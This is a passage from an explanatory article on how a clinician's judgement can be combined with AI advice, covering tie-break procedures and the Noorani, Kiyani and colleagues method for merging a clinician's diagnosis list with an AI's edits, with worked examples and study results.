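A second person accepted the AI's correct answers twice as often as someone defending her own first answer, but also overturned many more of the first person's correct answers. The procedure keeps each person's judgement free of AI influence, but it can lose information that only one person has. If only the first clinician has noticed the signs of a clot, a colleague who misses them will side with the AI. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements, and it would do worse than ordinary advice on any set of cases where the AI was usually wrong.

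Adding an explanation or details of the AI's accuracy did not reliably make AI advice work as well as the procedure. The procedure was clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons with such advice, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people did little better than chance, so a second person could not reliably settle a disagreement.

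The main drawback is the extra judgement needed whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At the average rate of about a third, a hospital with 1,000 cases would need some 330 extra judgements to get about 45 more cases right, or roughly seven per additional correct answer. That could be worthwhile for skin cancer but hardly for book reviews.

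A hospital could limit the cost by having junior doctors answer first and asking senior doctors only about the disagreements. In the five datasets where people could be sorted by their unaided accuracy, pairing someone from the least accurate third with a second person from the most accurate third gave results 17 points better than giving the less accurate person AI advice. Pairing anyone with a second person from the least accurate third gave slightly worse results than AI advice.

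The procedure has an advantage in this comparison because it uses two people on the hard cases, while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second opinion. A fairer test would let the advised person consult a colleague when she disagrees with the AI. The people in these datasets also didn't know that someone else might settle the case. In a real hospital, the first clinician might take less care if she expected a colleague to catch her mistakes.

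The hospital could also make use of caution by sending a case straight to the second clinician when the first says "I don't know".

### Combining a person's list with an AI's

A tie-break works when there are two possible answers, but a clinician with several illnesses in mind has more to contribute than a single vote. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, designed a way to combine her multi-option answer with an AI's knowledge. She proposes a list, and the AI may remove illnesses from it or add others. The aim is to make the final list as short as possible while meeting two requirements, which an organisation sets in advance:

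- If the person's list contains the true answer, the AI may remove it in at most a share ε of such cases.
- If the person's list misses the true answer, the AI must add it in at least a share 1 - δ of such cases.

With H for the person's list, C for the final list and Y for the true answer, the problem is to minimise the average length of C subject to

P(Y ∉ C | Y ∈ H) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C | Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 - δ

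Noorani and colleagues call a breach of the first kind "counterfactual harm" and success of the second kind "complementarity". Their use of "complementarity" is narrower than the sense in which a team beats both its members.

The best solution turns out to be simple. The AI estimates a probability p for every possible answer, and each answer then faces one of two thresholds:

- Keep an answer that the person proposed if 1 - p ≤ b.
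- Add an answer that the person did not propose if 1 - p ≤ a.

This works because every answer makes the list longer by one, however likely it is, so adding the likeliest answers first gives the shortest list that meets a requirement. There are two thresholds because there are two requirements, one for answers the person proposed and one for answers she left out.

Suppose the clinician proposes pneumonia and heart failure, and the thresholds are b = 0.95 and a = 0.70. Each of her diagnoses then needs a probability of at least 5% to stay on the list, and any other diagnosis needs at least 30% to be added.

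| Illness | Proposed by the clinician? | AI's probability | Probability needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Yes | 50% | 5% | Kept |
| Pulmonary embolism | No | 35% | 30% | Added |
| Pleurisy | No | 11% | 30% | Not added |
| Heart failure | Yes | 4% | 5% | Removed |

The final list is pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. If the clinician had proposed pleurisy (inflammation of the lining of the lungs), it would have stayed on the list despite the AI's low estimate of its probability. Her judgement counts because an illness she proposes needs a lower probability to stay on the list.

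The hospital sets the thresholds using past cases in which the true illness is known. Suppose the clinician's list contained the true illness in 800 of 1,000 such cases. The hospital sets threshold b so that the true illness would have stayed on the list in at least 760 of those 800, a loss of no more than 5%. It sets threshold a so that the AI would have added the true illness in at least 140 of the 200 cases she missed, or 70%. The final lists would then contain the true illness in about 900 cases, up from 800. The actual method adds a small safety margin because the number of past cases is limited.

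An AI can meet both requirements and still make the lists worse. If the clinician's lists contained the true illness in 980 of the 1,000 cases, the AI could remove 49 true illnesses and add only 14 while staying within the same limits. A hospital with excellent clinicians would therefore need a much stricter limit on removals, in this case below about 1.4%.

The limit is also an average, and the losses are uneven because the AI removes the answers it rates least likely. If the clinician suspects a rare illness because of something the patient told only her, the AI is especially likely to remove that illness. A 5% limit could therefore allow the loss of much of what only the clinician knew. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting her protect an entry from removal, but this would make the lists longer.

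The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble past ones, and clinicians may write their lists differently once they know that an AI will edit them. Noorani and colleagues therefore developed a version that adjusts the thresholds after every case. With a 5% limit, the threshold for keeping the clinician's suggestions loosens 19 times as much when the AI removes the correct answer as it tightens when the AI keeps it. These changes balance when the AI removes the correct answer in 5% of the cases, whatever the clinician does. But the method needs the correct answer to each case, which a hospital may discover months later or never.

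### Did the lists improve, and did real people use them?

The researchers compared the combined lists with lists from the person alone and from the AI alone. They matched the AI's lists to the combined lists as closely as possible in how often each contained the correct answer, so the main comparison is between their lengths.

| Task | Person's list | AI's list | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
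| Recognising very distorted images | 80% contain the truth; 2.00 entries | 91%; 1.65 entries | 90%; 1.49 entries |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | 87%; 1.95 entries | 93%; 1.95 entries | 93%; 1.65 entries |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | 87%; 1.95 entries | 90%; 9.12 entries | 93%; 3.14 entries |

With GPT-5, the combined lists were both shorter than the original ones and more likely to contain the true illness. With the weaker GPT-4o, they contained the truth just as often but were considerably longer, because the AI had to add more wrong illnesses to catch the right ones. A doctor might reasonably prefer the original list of two to a list of three that is only slightly more reliable. (For the image task, the paper lists δ as 0.70, but the results fit a recovery rate of 70%, which would make δ 0.30.)

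No clinician took part in these tests. The "person's" diagnoses came from a computer-generated set of patient records. The researchers built each image list from the most common answers of several people who had labelled the image for an earlier study. These lists were probably better than one person's, and nobody wrote them knowing that an AI would edit them.

The same team later tested a related method on live participants in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people each completed 20 trials of counting shapes in cluttered pictures. A participant saw a picture for one second and named a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had seen a blurrier or otherwise degraded version of the picture then gave its own list of numbers. The participant saw the picture again briefly, revised her range, saw a second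 AI list and gave a final range, which did not have to follow the AI's advice.

Participants tended to follow the AI's list, whether it led them towards the true number or away from it. With one version of the method, participants whose range included the true number dropped it 35.3% of the time if the AI's list left it out and 5.1% of the time if the list included it. With another version, participants whose range had missed the true number added it 35.8% of the time if the AI's list included it and 6.4% of the time if it did not.

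These comparisons may exaggerate the AI's influence, because the pictures on which it left out the true number were probably harder for people too. The researchers got better evidence by randomly assigning each participant to one of three versions of the AI, with different limits on the two kinds of error. People abandoned more of the true numbers they already had when the AI was allowed to drop more of them, and recovered more of those they had missed when the AI was required to recover more.

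An organisation can therefore use such limits to influence how much people still draw on their own knowledge when they receive advice. The experiment compared versions of the AI with one another, so it does not show how much better people did than they would have done alone. Participants also had to name exactly three numbers each time, so the results cannot show whether an AI's list encourages people to keep more possibilities open.
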